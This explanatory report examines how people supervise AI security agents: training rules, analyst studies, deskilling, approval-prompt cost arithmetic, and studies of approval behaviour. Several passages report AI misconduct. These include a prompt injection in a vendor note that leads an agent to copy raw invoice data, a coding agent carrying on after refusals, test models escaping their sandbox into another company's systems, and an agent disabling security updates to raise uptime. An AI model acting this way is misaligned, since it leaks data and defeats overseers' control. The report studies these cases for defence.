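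None of the AI Act applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

National authorities could start enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026. 9am.works, a website that covers the rules for freelancers, reports the European Commission's view that penalties are more likely when an authority can trace an incident to a lack of training. Bundesnetzagentur says that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It recommends keeping records of training but does not expect a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer.

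This requires very little of a company that supervises agents. It could run a short course on how language models work, adapt it slightly for the SOC, file the attendance list and reasonably claim to have complied, even if none of its analysts would have noticed the stolen database. Bundesnetzagentur's suggested syllabus is more demanding and ends with training for each role, but it is not binding. Whatever the minimum now is, the European Commission's guidance on the earlier wording is still right to warn that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

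The NICE Framework, a workforce framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, breaks cybersecurity work into tasks and lists the knowledge and skills each requires. One item is knowledge of command-line tools, which administrators and attackers both use to control computers by typing instructions. The framework also has an area called AI Security, which covers protecting AI systems from attack, containing them where organisations use them, and countering malicious uses of AI. A supervisor needs some of this knowledge because attackers may try to manipulate her agent, but being good at protecting an agent doesn't guarantee that she can tell when its verdict is wrong.

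ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its European Cybersecurity Skills Framework in 2022, before such agents were in common use. The framework describes twelve roles, including incident responder, auditor and risk manager, but not a supervisor of AI agents. An employer could take much of the necessary subject knowledge from the incident responder's profile.

ENISA's 2022 profiles and NICE's description of AI Security do not specify how much an analyst must know when an agent does the investigating, how well she should know the agent's errors, or how to test whether she can catch them. Employers have to write these requirements into the job description themselves.

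### How analysts use the tools

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts were volunteers and could ask about anything in their work as long as they did not submit confidential data. GPT-4 was only a chatbot, with no access to the internet or the company's systems. Three researchers sorted the queries by task, subject and phrasing.

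Analysts mostly wanted help understanding or writing something. About 31% of their queries were about commands, often to find out what one did. Another 22% were requests for help with text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Most exchanges were brief. One analyst sent about 600 queries, but 34 of the 45 analysts were in the low-use group. Singh and colleagues concluded that analysts kept the important decisions for themselves, and advised that investigation tools favour evidence over recommendations.

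Singh and colleagues could match 93% of the queries to at least one item in the NICE Framework. This shows that the analysts were asking about their jobs, but not that they had the matching skills. An analyst who asks what a command does because she doesn't know would have trouble noticing a wrong answer. The study did not grade the answers, so its data cannot show how often analysts missed wrong ones.

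Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, studied how analysts come to trust a tool. Two doctoral researchers joined the SOC of a multinational company for six months in 2025 and built tools with its staff. One tool wrote queries to search security logs, another drafted reports on the causes of incidents, and a third looked for machines that had stopped reporting to the security system.

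Analysts disliked the query tool at first. The researchers had relied mainly on the software vendor's examples, and the tool filled its queries with generic or invented values. Analysts began to use the tool more after the researchers added a box for pasting in logs and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work.

According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They considered whether they could quickly compare a result with what they already knew, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking took longer than the tool saved. The comparison works only for someone who already knows something relevant. One participant said of a tool, "It helps with things I don't know", which is a good reason to use it but makes its output harder to check. Hahn and colleagues judged the tools by analysts' opinions and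 continued use, so they could not say how many errors the checks caught.

The university study comes closest to showing people supervising an agent that investigates on its own. Two doctoral researchers worked in the SOC as analysts for 14 months and offered their agent to colleagues for the last four. The managers gave access only to more experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the job, to reduce the risk of users missing incorrect information. Six analysts used the agent on 108 tickets, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed.

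The analysts hardly used the agent at first. They usually attached screenshots from their sources, but the agent gave them its results as text, which a language model could have made up. They became much more willing to use it after the researchers programmed its tools to capture the source pages, which let the analysts check the evidence without repeating the searches.

Analysts kept at least some of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. This suggests that they were making their own judgements. However, every outright reversal changed a verdict from malicious to harmless, and the analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's harmless verdicts.

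Those 38 verdicts may well have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and the analysts had seen the agent's reasoning before they decided. The study therefore gives good evidence that experienced analysts will overrule an agent that raises too many alarms, but almost no evidence that they would catch an attack the agent had dismissed.

### How future supervisors will learn

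Toward the end of the university study, one of the agent's heaviest users said they no longer worked tickets without it. That analyst had at least learned the job without an agent. The SOC employs students for one to two years and serves partly as a place for them to learn. If an agent takes over the routine tickets, later students may never get the same practice.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automated systems depended on the skills of monitors who had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would have no chance to acquire those skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this warning to cybersecurity, where entry-level tasks have also served as training.

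Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of an existing skill through prolonged reliance on AI. An employer can detect deskilling by comparing a person's performance with their earlier results, and can in principle reverse it by having them practise the skill again. A junior analyst who never learned to investigate has no earlier results to compare, so her employer may discover the gap only when the agent fails.

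None of the three studies of how analysts use language models tested how well the analysts worked without them, and there seem to be no direct measurements of skill loss among security staff. Thurner and colleagues report that one analyst worried about such a loss, compared it to people forgetting how to read a paper map, and predicted a generation that relies completely on language models. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the eSentire study, plans to examine two years of data from analysts. This could show whether they rely on the model more over time, but measuring their skills would require testing them without it.

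Evidence from general problem-solving is suggestive at best. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study, reports that participants' ability to check AI output appeared to erode as they used AI more. Their use of AI for regular work rose from 19.0% in the first wave to 65.2% in the third. This growing reliance could lead to a loss of skill but does not prove one.

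The most discussed measurement comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after several centres introduced AI assistance. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections to the study. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study included only 19 doctors. It did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Two other measures, adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, although a real loss of skill should probably have affected them. An earlier randomised trial also found that this type of AI did not improve detection.

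The colonoscopy study gives a SOC reason to check for skill loss, but it is a poor guide to how much to expect. Doctors using the AI still watch the whole procedure, whereas an analyst may never see the alerts that an agent closes. She would then get less practice than the doctors did, so her skills could fade faster. The two tasks also use different skills, which may fade at different rates. Finding a growth depends heavily on noticing something in a moving image, while investigating an alert depends more on working out what happened.

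Aviation may be a closer comparison in that respect. The same paper cites research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. An analyst needs much the same abilities when her agent is wrong.

Agents may also help people learn. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training tool had made onboarding much faster, and a new recruit in Hahn's study used the incident-report tool to work out how to begin investigations. Losing some of the junior work also does little harm. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, observes that analysts who cannot move beyond playbooks often stagnate, burn out and leave. Still, faster onboarding shows only that recruits become useful sooner with the tool, and they may not be able to do the work without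 it.

*Toss If Perishable* also helps a SOC decide which skills to protect. Analysts can forget the features of a particular tool once they stop using it, but reasoning and problem-solving are useful with any tool. The study found that training with realistic scenarios can focus on reasoning, and that trainees enjoyed it and thought it would help their careers. Their approval doesn't prove that they learned to investigate, so a SOC should also test whether they can.

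One way to do this would be to give every analyst old alerts with known answers every few months, with the agent switched off. Juniors could also work some live tickets by hand before seeing the agent's report. This would take time. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of the time on a ticket, so working one by hand would take roughly 1.4 to 2 times as long, and probably longer for a beginner.

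## Deciding which actions need human approval

Even a skilled analyst with the authority to refuse actions can check only part of what an agent does in a shift, so her employer has to choose which actions need her approval. This is usually done with an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. Too few prompts leave dangerous actions unchecked, while too many slow the defence and wear out the reviewer.

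### How to sort an agent's actions

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. The guidance includes no scoring scheme, so each organisation has to work out how to apply the criteria to its own systems.

Impact depends on the target as much as on the action. Isolating an office worker's laptop (cutting it off from the network) may interrupt their work for a morning. Isolating a machine that processes a hospital's blood tests could delay treatment for dozens of patients. Listing "isolate a machine" as a low-impact action would ignore this difference.

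The agencies do not say which event's likelihood they mean, but for approvals the most useful one is the chance that the proposed action is wrong. That chance can be high even for an accurate agent. If the agent in the earlier phishing example had deleted all 140 emails it flagged, about a third of the deletions would have been mistakes.

Reversing an action takes a technical means of undoing it and somebody who notices the mistake. A wrongly closed phishing report is easy to reopen, but nobody complains about it, so the mistake may go unnoticed. An organisation should therefore treat closing a report as harder to reverse than it looks.

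An action's effect also isn't always clear from its name. Suppose an agent needs approval to shut down a payment server but not to disable an account. It could still stop payments without approval by disabling the account that the server's software uses to reach its database. The agencies want designs that prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself. A list of forbidden commands won't do that unless someone who knows the systems has traced what the permitted commands can do.

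### What the agencies reserve for people

The agencies' rule is that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. This makes sense because an agent that has misjudged a case may well also misjudge whether it needs approval. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. This improves uptime, the agent's only measure of success, so the agent has no reason to request approval. An attacker who has manipulated an agent could also make it treat approval as unnecessary.

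The agent may still ask for approval more often than its operators require. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, in addition to seeking the mandatory approvals.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an AI agent takes them. They give three examples where an error would do serious damage: system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. A reset can erase the traces of how an attacker got in. Network egress is data leaving the organisation's network, which is usually the last step in a data theft.

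Requiring approval for all network egress would, if applied literally, stop most security agents from working, since an agent that checks a web address's reputation has to send the address to an outside service. A SOC could instead approve a list of destinations in advance and require approval only for new ones. The list would have to contain exact addresses, since a list of approved providers would have allowed the theft in the earlier backup example.

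The agencies treat logs more strictly. Any request to delete logs or audit records should be quarantined until a person reviews and approves it. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical patching agent that cleaned up the firewall logs because an insider asked it to. They also advise running agents in isolated areas where they cannot write to logs.

The agencies accept agreement among several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but also want a person's approval when the stakes are high. They don't define the boundary between moderate and high stakes. Agreement is weak evidence if the agents run on similar models, which can fail on the same inputs, as Reid and colleagues warned. A checking agent would be more useful if it ran on a different model and looked up the evidence itself.

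An agent may ignore an approval rule that is only written in its instructions. The agencies therefore recommend issuing credentials for privileged actions only at the moment of use. For example, an agent cannot shut down the payment server before someone approves if it does not yet have the password. The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass human approval.

### When approval is worth the wait

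The criteria help to rank actions by danger, but they don't settle whether a prompt does more good than harm. For that, an organisation also has to consider what the wait costs and how good the reviewer is. A simple decision rule brings these together. For one type of action, let:

- p be the chance that the action is wrong;
- c be the chance that a reviewer catches it if it is wrong;
- L be the loss if a wrong action runs;
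- D be the loss from delaying a right action;
- h be the cost of the reviewer's time.

Without approval, the expected loss from mistakes is p·L. With approval, the reviewer still misses some mistakes, which cost p·(1−c)·L on average. The organisation also pays (1−p)·D for holding up actions that were right, and h for the review. Approval is better when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

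p·c·L > (1−p)·D + h

The left side is the damage that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what it costs to have her there.

In this example, which uses invented figures, an agent proposes to isolate a laptop it believes an attacker controls. One in ten of these proposals is wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones. A mistaken isolation costs £200 in lost work, and each review costs £10. Approval takes 15 minutes. If an attacker does control the laptop, they have a 1% chance in that time of reaching other machines and doing £50,000 of damage, so the expected damage from the delay, D, is £500.

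Now suppose the agent proposes to shut down a payment server. The chances of an error and of catching it are the same, but a mistaken shutdown stops a retailer's sales for several hours and costs £300,000. An attacker on the server has a 1% chance of stealing £500,000 worth of card data during the 15 minutes, so D is £5,000. Review by a senior person costs £100.

| | Isolate one laptop | Shut down the payment server |
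|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (c) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss if a wrong action runs (L) | £200 | £300,000 |
| Loss from delaying a right action (D) | £500 | £5,000 |
| Cost of review (h) | £10 | £100 |
| Damage prevented, p·c·L | £16 | £24,000 |
| Cost of approval, (1−p)·D + h | £460 | £4,600 |

For the laptop, the company would spend £460 on approval to prevent £16 of damage. Approval would be worthwhile only if the delay cost less than about £7. For the server, approval would prevent about five times as much damage as it costs.

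Whether action on the server should need approval depends on how quickly an approver can respond. If the attacker's chance of success grows steadily with time, requiring approval is no longer worthwhile once the wait exceeds about 80 minutes. On these figures, if a company's only authorised approver is asleep and a decision would take two hours, the company would do better to let the agent act. It would do better still to give someone on the night shift the authority to decide.

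The same arithmetic supports the agencies' strictness about logs. Suppose only 1% of requests to delete logs are wrong, but each wrong deletion destroys £100,000 worth of evidence. Delaying a legitimate deletion costs almost nothing, and a review costs £20. Requiring approval saves money as long as the reviewer catches more than one in 50 of the wrong requests.

It also casts doubt on letting agents close phishing reports without review. In the earlier example, the agent closed 860 reports, five of them wrongly. If a half-hour review costs £25 and catches 90% of the mistakes, reviewing every closure saves money if a missed attack costs more than about £4,800 on average. Many successful phishing attacks cost far more than that, although many others cause no loss. The company would still need 430 hours of staff time to do the reviews.

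The rule leaves out several things, including the chance that a reviewer refuses a correct action. The university's analysts may have done this when they changed some of their agent's verdicts from malicious to harmless. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the necessary server shutdowns, and each refusal costs £200,000, the cost of approval rises from £4,600 to £13,600, so approval still saves money, but much less.

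Averages can also mislead when a single mistake could ruin the company. Such a company may reasonably require more approval than the rule recommends. Attackers can also try to raise p, so it is not a fixed property of the agent. An attacker who learns that an agent isolates machines without asking could do damage by planting false signs of infection on hundreds of them.

### When the reviewer catches little

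The quantity c is probably the easiest in the rule to overestimate. Companies can estimate L from past outages, but few know how many of an agent's mistakes their reviewers catch, and automation bias gives them reason to expect that the number is lower than they would like.

Suppose the person who approves server shutdowns catches only 10% of the wrong ones. The damage she prevents falls from £24,000 to £3,000, but approval still costs £4,600, so asking her leaves the company £1,600 worse off on average each time. On these figures, she would have to catch about 15% of wrong shutdowns for approval to break even. The company may not notice the problem, because it will have a record of a qualified person approving every shutdown.

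Letting the agent shut down servers alone is also a bad arrangement, because its mistakes would still cost an average of £30,000 per proposed shutdown. The company could keep the job for its staff, improve the evidence the reviewer sees, or give the agent a milder action. For instance, the agent might block all the server's connections except the one to the payment processor, so that sales continue. If a mistake then cost £20,000, an unsupervised agent's mistakes would cost £2,000 on average per proposal. That is less than the £10,600 that full shutdowns would cost even with the good reviewer, provided the milder action stops the attacker equally well.

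The rule also treats each type of action separately, although the same person may review them all. A laptop prompt may take her only seconds, but such prompts can make her less attentive when she reviews a server shutdown. If they lower her chance of catching a wrong shutdown from 80% to 50%, each proposed shutdown costs the company another £9,000 on average.

A second agent, by contrast, can check a proposal in seconds for very little money. Even if it caught only 10% of wrong shutdowns, it would prevent £3,000 of damage, so long as it rarely blocked a right one. This supports the agencies' use of several agents at moderate stakes, but it is a weak reason to rely on the agents' agreement when stakes are high. The mistakes that get past the second agent are probably the most convincing ones, so the person who reviews the proposal next may also find them hard to catch.

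### The dispute over speed

Impact, likelihood and reversibility describe the danger of acting but not the danger of waiting, which is D in the rule. Much of the disagreement about agents in cyber defence is about how large D has become.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are the most cautious. They write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment of risk over efficiency. This is in slight tension with their advice on approving high-stakes actions. The two are compatible if the approvals are a safeguard for when an agent goes beyond its low-risk work, or preparation for a time when organisations trust agents with more.

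The best argument for the agencies' caution is that nobody yet knows how often an agent will be wrong well enough to calculate the risk. The agencies warn that tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes and may capture real conditions only partially, and that agents may behave differently when being evaluated. An organisation that cannot estimate how often its agent is wrong can still limit the damage from a mistake by keeping the agent away from important systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped to write the guidance, similarly advises organisations not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot follow or contain, in advice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

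The weakness of this position is that attacks continue while better tests are being developed. The UK *Security Minister's speech to CyberUK 2026* (2026) gives the opposing view: "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy."

### Cyber Shield

The NCSC also has the most ambitious plan to remove the wait for human approval. In July 2026 it set out Cyber Shield, a proposed national defence system it is developing with the UK government's science and technology department. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, without necessarily needing human intervention. The agents would work within limits set by the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators.

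The plan includes sharing information between organisations, so that agents can contain attackers that another organisation has already encountered, and blocking known malicious internet domains nationwide. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but that systems cannot yet fix vulnerabilities fully autonomously. The NCSC gave no timeline. GCHQ, its parent intelligence agency, had earlier spoken of having the capability in operation within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

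The argument for Cyber Shield, the NCSC's AI-powered national cyber defence, is that AI has made delay more harmful. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers' activities "that once took weeks can now take minutes". A 15-minute approval hardly matters if an attacker needs a week to get from the first laptop to the customer database, but if the attacker needs 20 minutes, it may use up most of the time available to stop the theft. Human reviewers also can't keep up with the number of decisions involved in defending a whole country's networks, however good they are at each one.

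The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will favour defence in the long run, but argues that slow adoption by defenders gives attackers a window of opportunity. It is far from settled which side has the advantage in cyber conflict. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature for attackers and nine for defenders.

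Practitioners' doubts about Cyber Shield are mostly about problems outside the agents themselves. One told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching will keep defence from reaching machine speed. Another asked whether anyone would act on all the weaknesses the agents found. A third said the organisations suffering breaches today are mostly failing at basics such as strong passwords. Removing a 15-minute approval will not help a company much if it takes three months to install a patch.

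### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why defenders cannot simply match attackers' use of AI. He begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political. An attacker wants to know whether an exploit exists for a vulnerability, or how to avoid detection. Defenders also need money to replace an old server, or agreement on when to interrupt a service for patching. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, concludes that an AI product will not get a firewall change approved.

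*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out two further steps in Chismon's argument. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success when the exploit works or the malware contacts its owner. A defender's agent often gets no such signal. If it changes a firewall rule and then sees no attack, the rule may have blocked one or nobody may have tried.

The defender's agent also acts on the live systems it protects. A patch can take down the VPN that staff use to work remotely, and a new firewall rule can break part of the business. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that to some board members, a botched defensive action that knocks out the company's IT would look much like an attack, except that they can't hold an attacker to account.

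The decision rule helps explain the imbalance. When an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attack usually just fails and the attacker can try again. The attacker's L is therefore close to zero, which leaves little reason to pay for a reviewer or accept a delay. A defender's L can be as large as the value of the whole business, so defenders will be slower even with identical agents.

Chismon's argument is strongest for patches and firewall changes. An hour's delay seldom matters much for these, and a person who knows the business may foresee a problem that the agent cannot. The argument is weaker for containing an attack in progress, where 15 minutes can matter a great deal and the action may be easy to undo. A manager can also be answerable for an action without approving it at the time, as she can be for a sprinkler system that starts automatically.

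He leaves room for automation, and his post gives five tests for judging its risk: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. Heaton describes the NCSC's suggested starting point as tools that advise people, cover a limited set of systems and are easy to undo. For now, Chismon says, organisations should not rely on agents to defend them, and making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is still an unsolved problem.

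Chismon and the Cyber Shield team work for the same agency, and their positions are compatible if Cyber Shield is a goal and his post describes the present. But the pressure to move faster is growing. Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. In late November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* gave advice on attacks made with "agentic offensive frameworks". A week later, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, addressed to all organisations.

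### Australia's position and approval in advance

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a middle position in advice on 24 July, prompted by an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to test the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. To get the solution to their test, the models broke out of the test environment, partly through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software, and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

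The directorate concluded that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It encourages organisations to keep adopting them, but to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and give agents more freedom only as confidence in them grows. High-impact or sensitive actions should need human approval, higher-risk activities should have clear approval points, and people should be able to reverse agents' actions where necessary.

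The incident is the best argument for this position because it gives organisations reason both to use agents and to limit what they do on their own. Slow defence is more dangerous when models can find their own way into another company's systems. The incident also shows that a capable agent may go far beyond its task to complete it, although a test with the safeguards off is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. The directorate's advice is less helpful in the hardest cases, where an action is both high-impact and urgent, as shutting down a payment server can be.

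For some of those cases, a person can approve a type of action in advance. The limits that owners would set for Cyber Shield's agents could work this way. A company might let its agent isolate any office laptop that shows two specified signs of attack, but never a server, and require it to notify the analyst on duty immediately. A person has already judged the risk, so each isolation can go ahead without delay, and the analyst is on the loop and can reverse a mistake. This fits the agencies' principle that people decide when approval is necessary.

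Such permission needs a limit on the number of actions, because an agent may make many mistakes at once. Suppose a routine software update makes every laptop in a company of 2,000 look infected. At £200 each, isolating them all would cost £400,000, and probably much more if nobody could serve customers. An agent that has to stop and ask a person after five isolations in an hour would still deal with most real intrusions immediately, but the bad update would lead it to isolate only five laptops before it had to ask.

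Advance approval suits some parts of Cyber Shield better than others. Blocking a domain that several sources have confirmed as malicious is fairly predictable and easy to reverse, although a mistake could affect the whole country. Installing a patch on a hospital's systems is much less predictable, and restoring the old version may not repair what broke in the meantime. A defender could reasonably automate domain blocking years before hospital patching.

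## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Several tests in 2026 measured how many of an agent's mistakes people catch when they answer approval prompts. The participants, mostly consumers and volunteers rather than security staff, did poorly. Companies still rely on these prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined.

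### One prompt from start to finish

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then proposes to send the file to the auditor.

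The proposal is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the email tool, the file and the auditor's address. The agent's language model can't send anything itself. A program called a harness checks each of the model's requests against the rules for that kind of action before carrying it out. If the rules require approval, the harness pauses and shows a prompt.

The user sees a prompt such as "Send report.csv to the auditor?" She can tell from it that the recipient is the right one and that sending a report is part of the job, but not what the file contains or how the agent made it. Each part of the request is allowed. The problem occurred several steps earlier, when the agent copied the raw rows.

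Prompts for technical actions can be even harder to judge. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, reproduce one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. A programmer could check that script by reading it carefully. A short command can reveal less than a long one, because approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show.

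If the user approves an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. A session can include hundreds of these steps. Many prompts also let the user approve more than one action at a time. The Codex prompt had an option to stop asking about that type of edit, so one click would approve later edits the user had not seen. Wang and colleagues warn that such permissions accumulate, and they found only two systems with any way to narrow them.

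If the user refuses a request, the harness blocks that action, but the agent still has its task and may look for another way to do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer describes refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The developer couldn't tell whether Codex's new approach respected the refusals.

The same thing could easily happen in a SOC. Suppose an analyst refuses to let an agent disable a payroll manager's account because the manager is running payroll. The agent might reset the account's password instead, which would also lock the manager out. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Where a tool can't do this, the analyst would be safer removing the agent's access to the account than explaining her reasons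 to it. This is because Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow explicit instructions.

A refusal is also useless if it comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval after doing something irreversible is only notifying the person. To have real control, the person must be able to inspect the evidence, change the plan, pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state.

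### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on whether people refuse the right requests. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none working in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the user's request. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as reading the user's private messages.

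Yan compared three designs:

- In per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- In automated review, a language model had decided in advance which actions could go ahead and which needed a person's decision. It allowed eight and referred ten to the 44 people in this group, including all seven cases of overreach.
- With standing rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The assistant then followed their rules, and the five actions outside these categories went ahead automatically.

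Standing rules gave the weakest protection, even though people set them calmly before the agent did anything. People using them blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 54% under automated review and 60% under per-action approval. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated the gap between standing rules and per-action approval at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

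The rules failed mainly because people used most of them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules turned most of the overreach into prompts, and people approved two-thirds of those. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

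| Overreach shown in a prompt | Approved, per-action approval | Approved, automated review | Approved, standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
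| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Yan could not establish why people with standing rules approved so much more. Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. Ten of the 35 people chose "never" for private information, so the assistant never asked them about it, and they were probably the ones most likely to refuse. This can't explain the whole difference, though. Thirty-one of the 35 saw the prompt for the lounge pass and 19 approved it. If the other four had all refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, well above the 32% under per-action approval. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since people with standing rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Perhaps setting some rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous decisions, but nobody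 has tested this.

All three groups read the same plain descriptions, so unclear wording doesn't explain the approvals either. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 12 still let the assistant read their private messages. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. All three groups also reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them, so a company shouldn't judge its prompts by asking staff whether they feel that way.

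The automated reviewer did better than the people it referred cases to. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but people then approved them 46% of the time. If it had refused every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven but also blocked three of the 11 necessary actions, including the user's ride to the airport.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to trained security staff. The participants were paid $10 for about 11 minutes and had none of their own money or data at risk. Some of the overreach was arguably helpful, which is probably why nearly everyone let the assistant ring the airport. An analyst has written procedures to follow, knows what a dangerous action looks like and may have to explain her decisions afterwards. But her approval prompts are full of technical commands, and she may see hundreds in a shift.

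The finding about "ask" probably does carry over, because it concerns what the rule does, not who writes it. Choosing "ask" over "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision until someone has less time to make it. A SOC that marks most of its agent's actions "ask" still has to decide which of them it would ever refuse. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has repeatedly approved while still asking about new recipients.

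### What experienced users do

Software developers resemble security analysts more closely, since they understand the commands and work with agents every day. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but kept getting similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring".

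The practitioners were careful about certain requests. Some 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% pay more attention when a request is unexpected. More than half would never give an agent full administrator rights. Focusing on risky or unexpected requests is a sensible use of limited attention, but it would not help with the auditor's report, because sending that file is expected and routine.

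All of this is self-reported, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent actually approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. The website Hyrax reports one by Anthropic in which testers met a disguised dangerous command while using the agent. They caught it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, with no decline. Anthropic benefits if customers let its agents run for longer, so the test is worth repeating independently. If the result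 holds, it weakens the case for approving actions one at a time. In the earlier payment server example, the reviewer had to catch about 15% of wrong shutdowns for her approval to be worthwhile.

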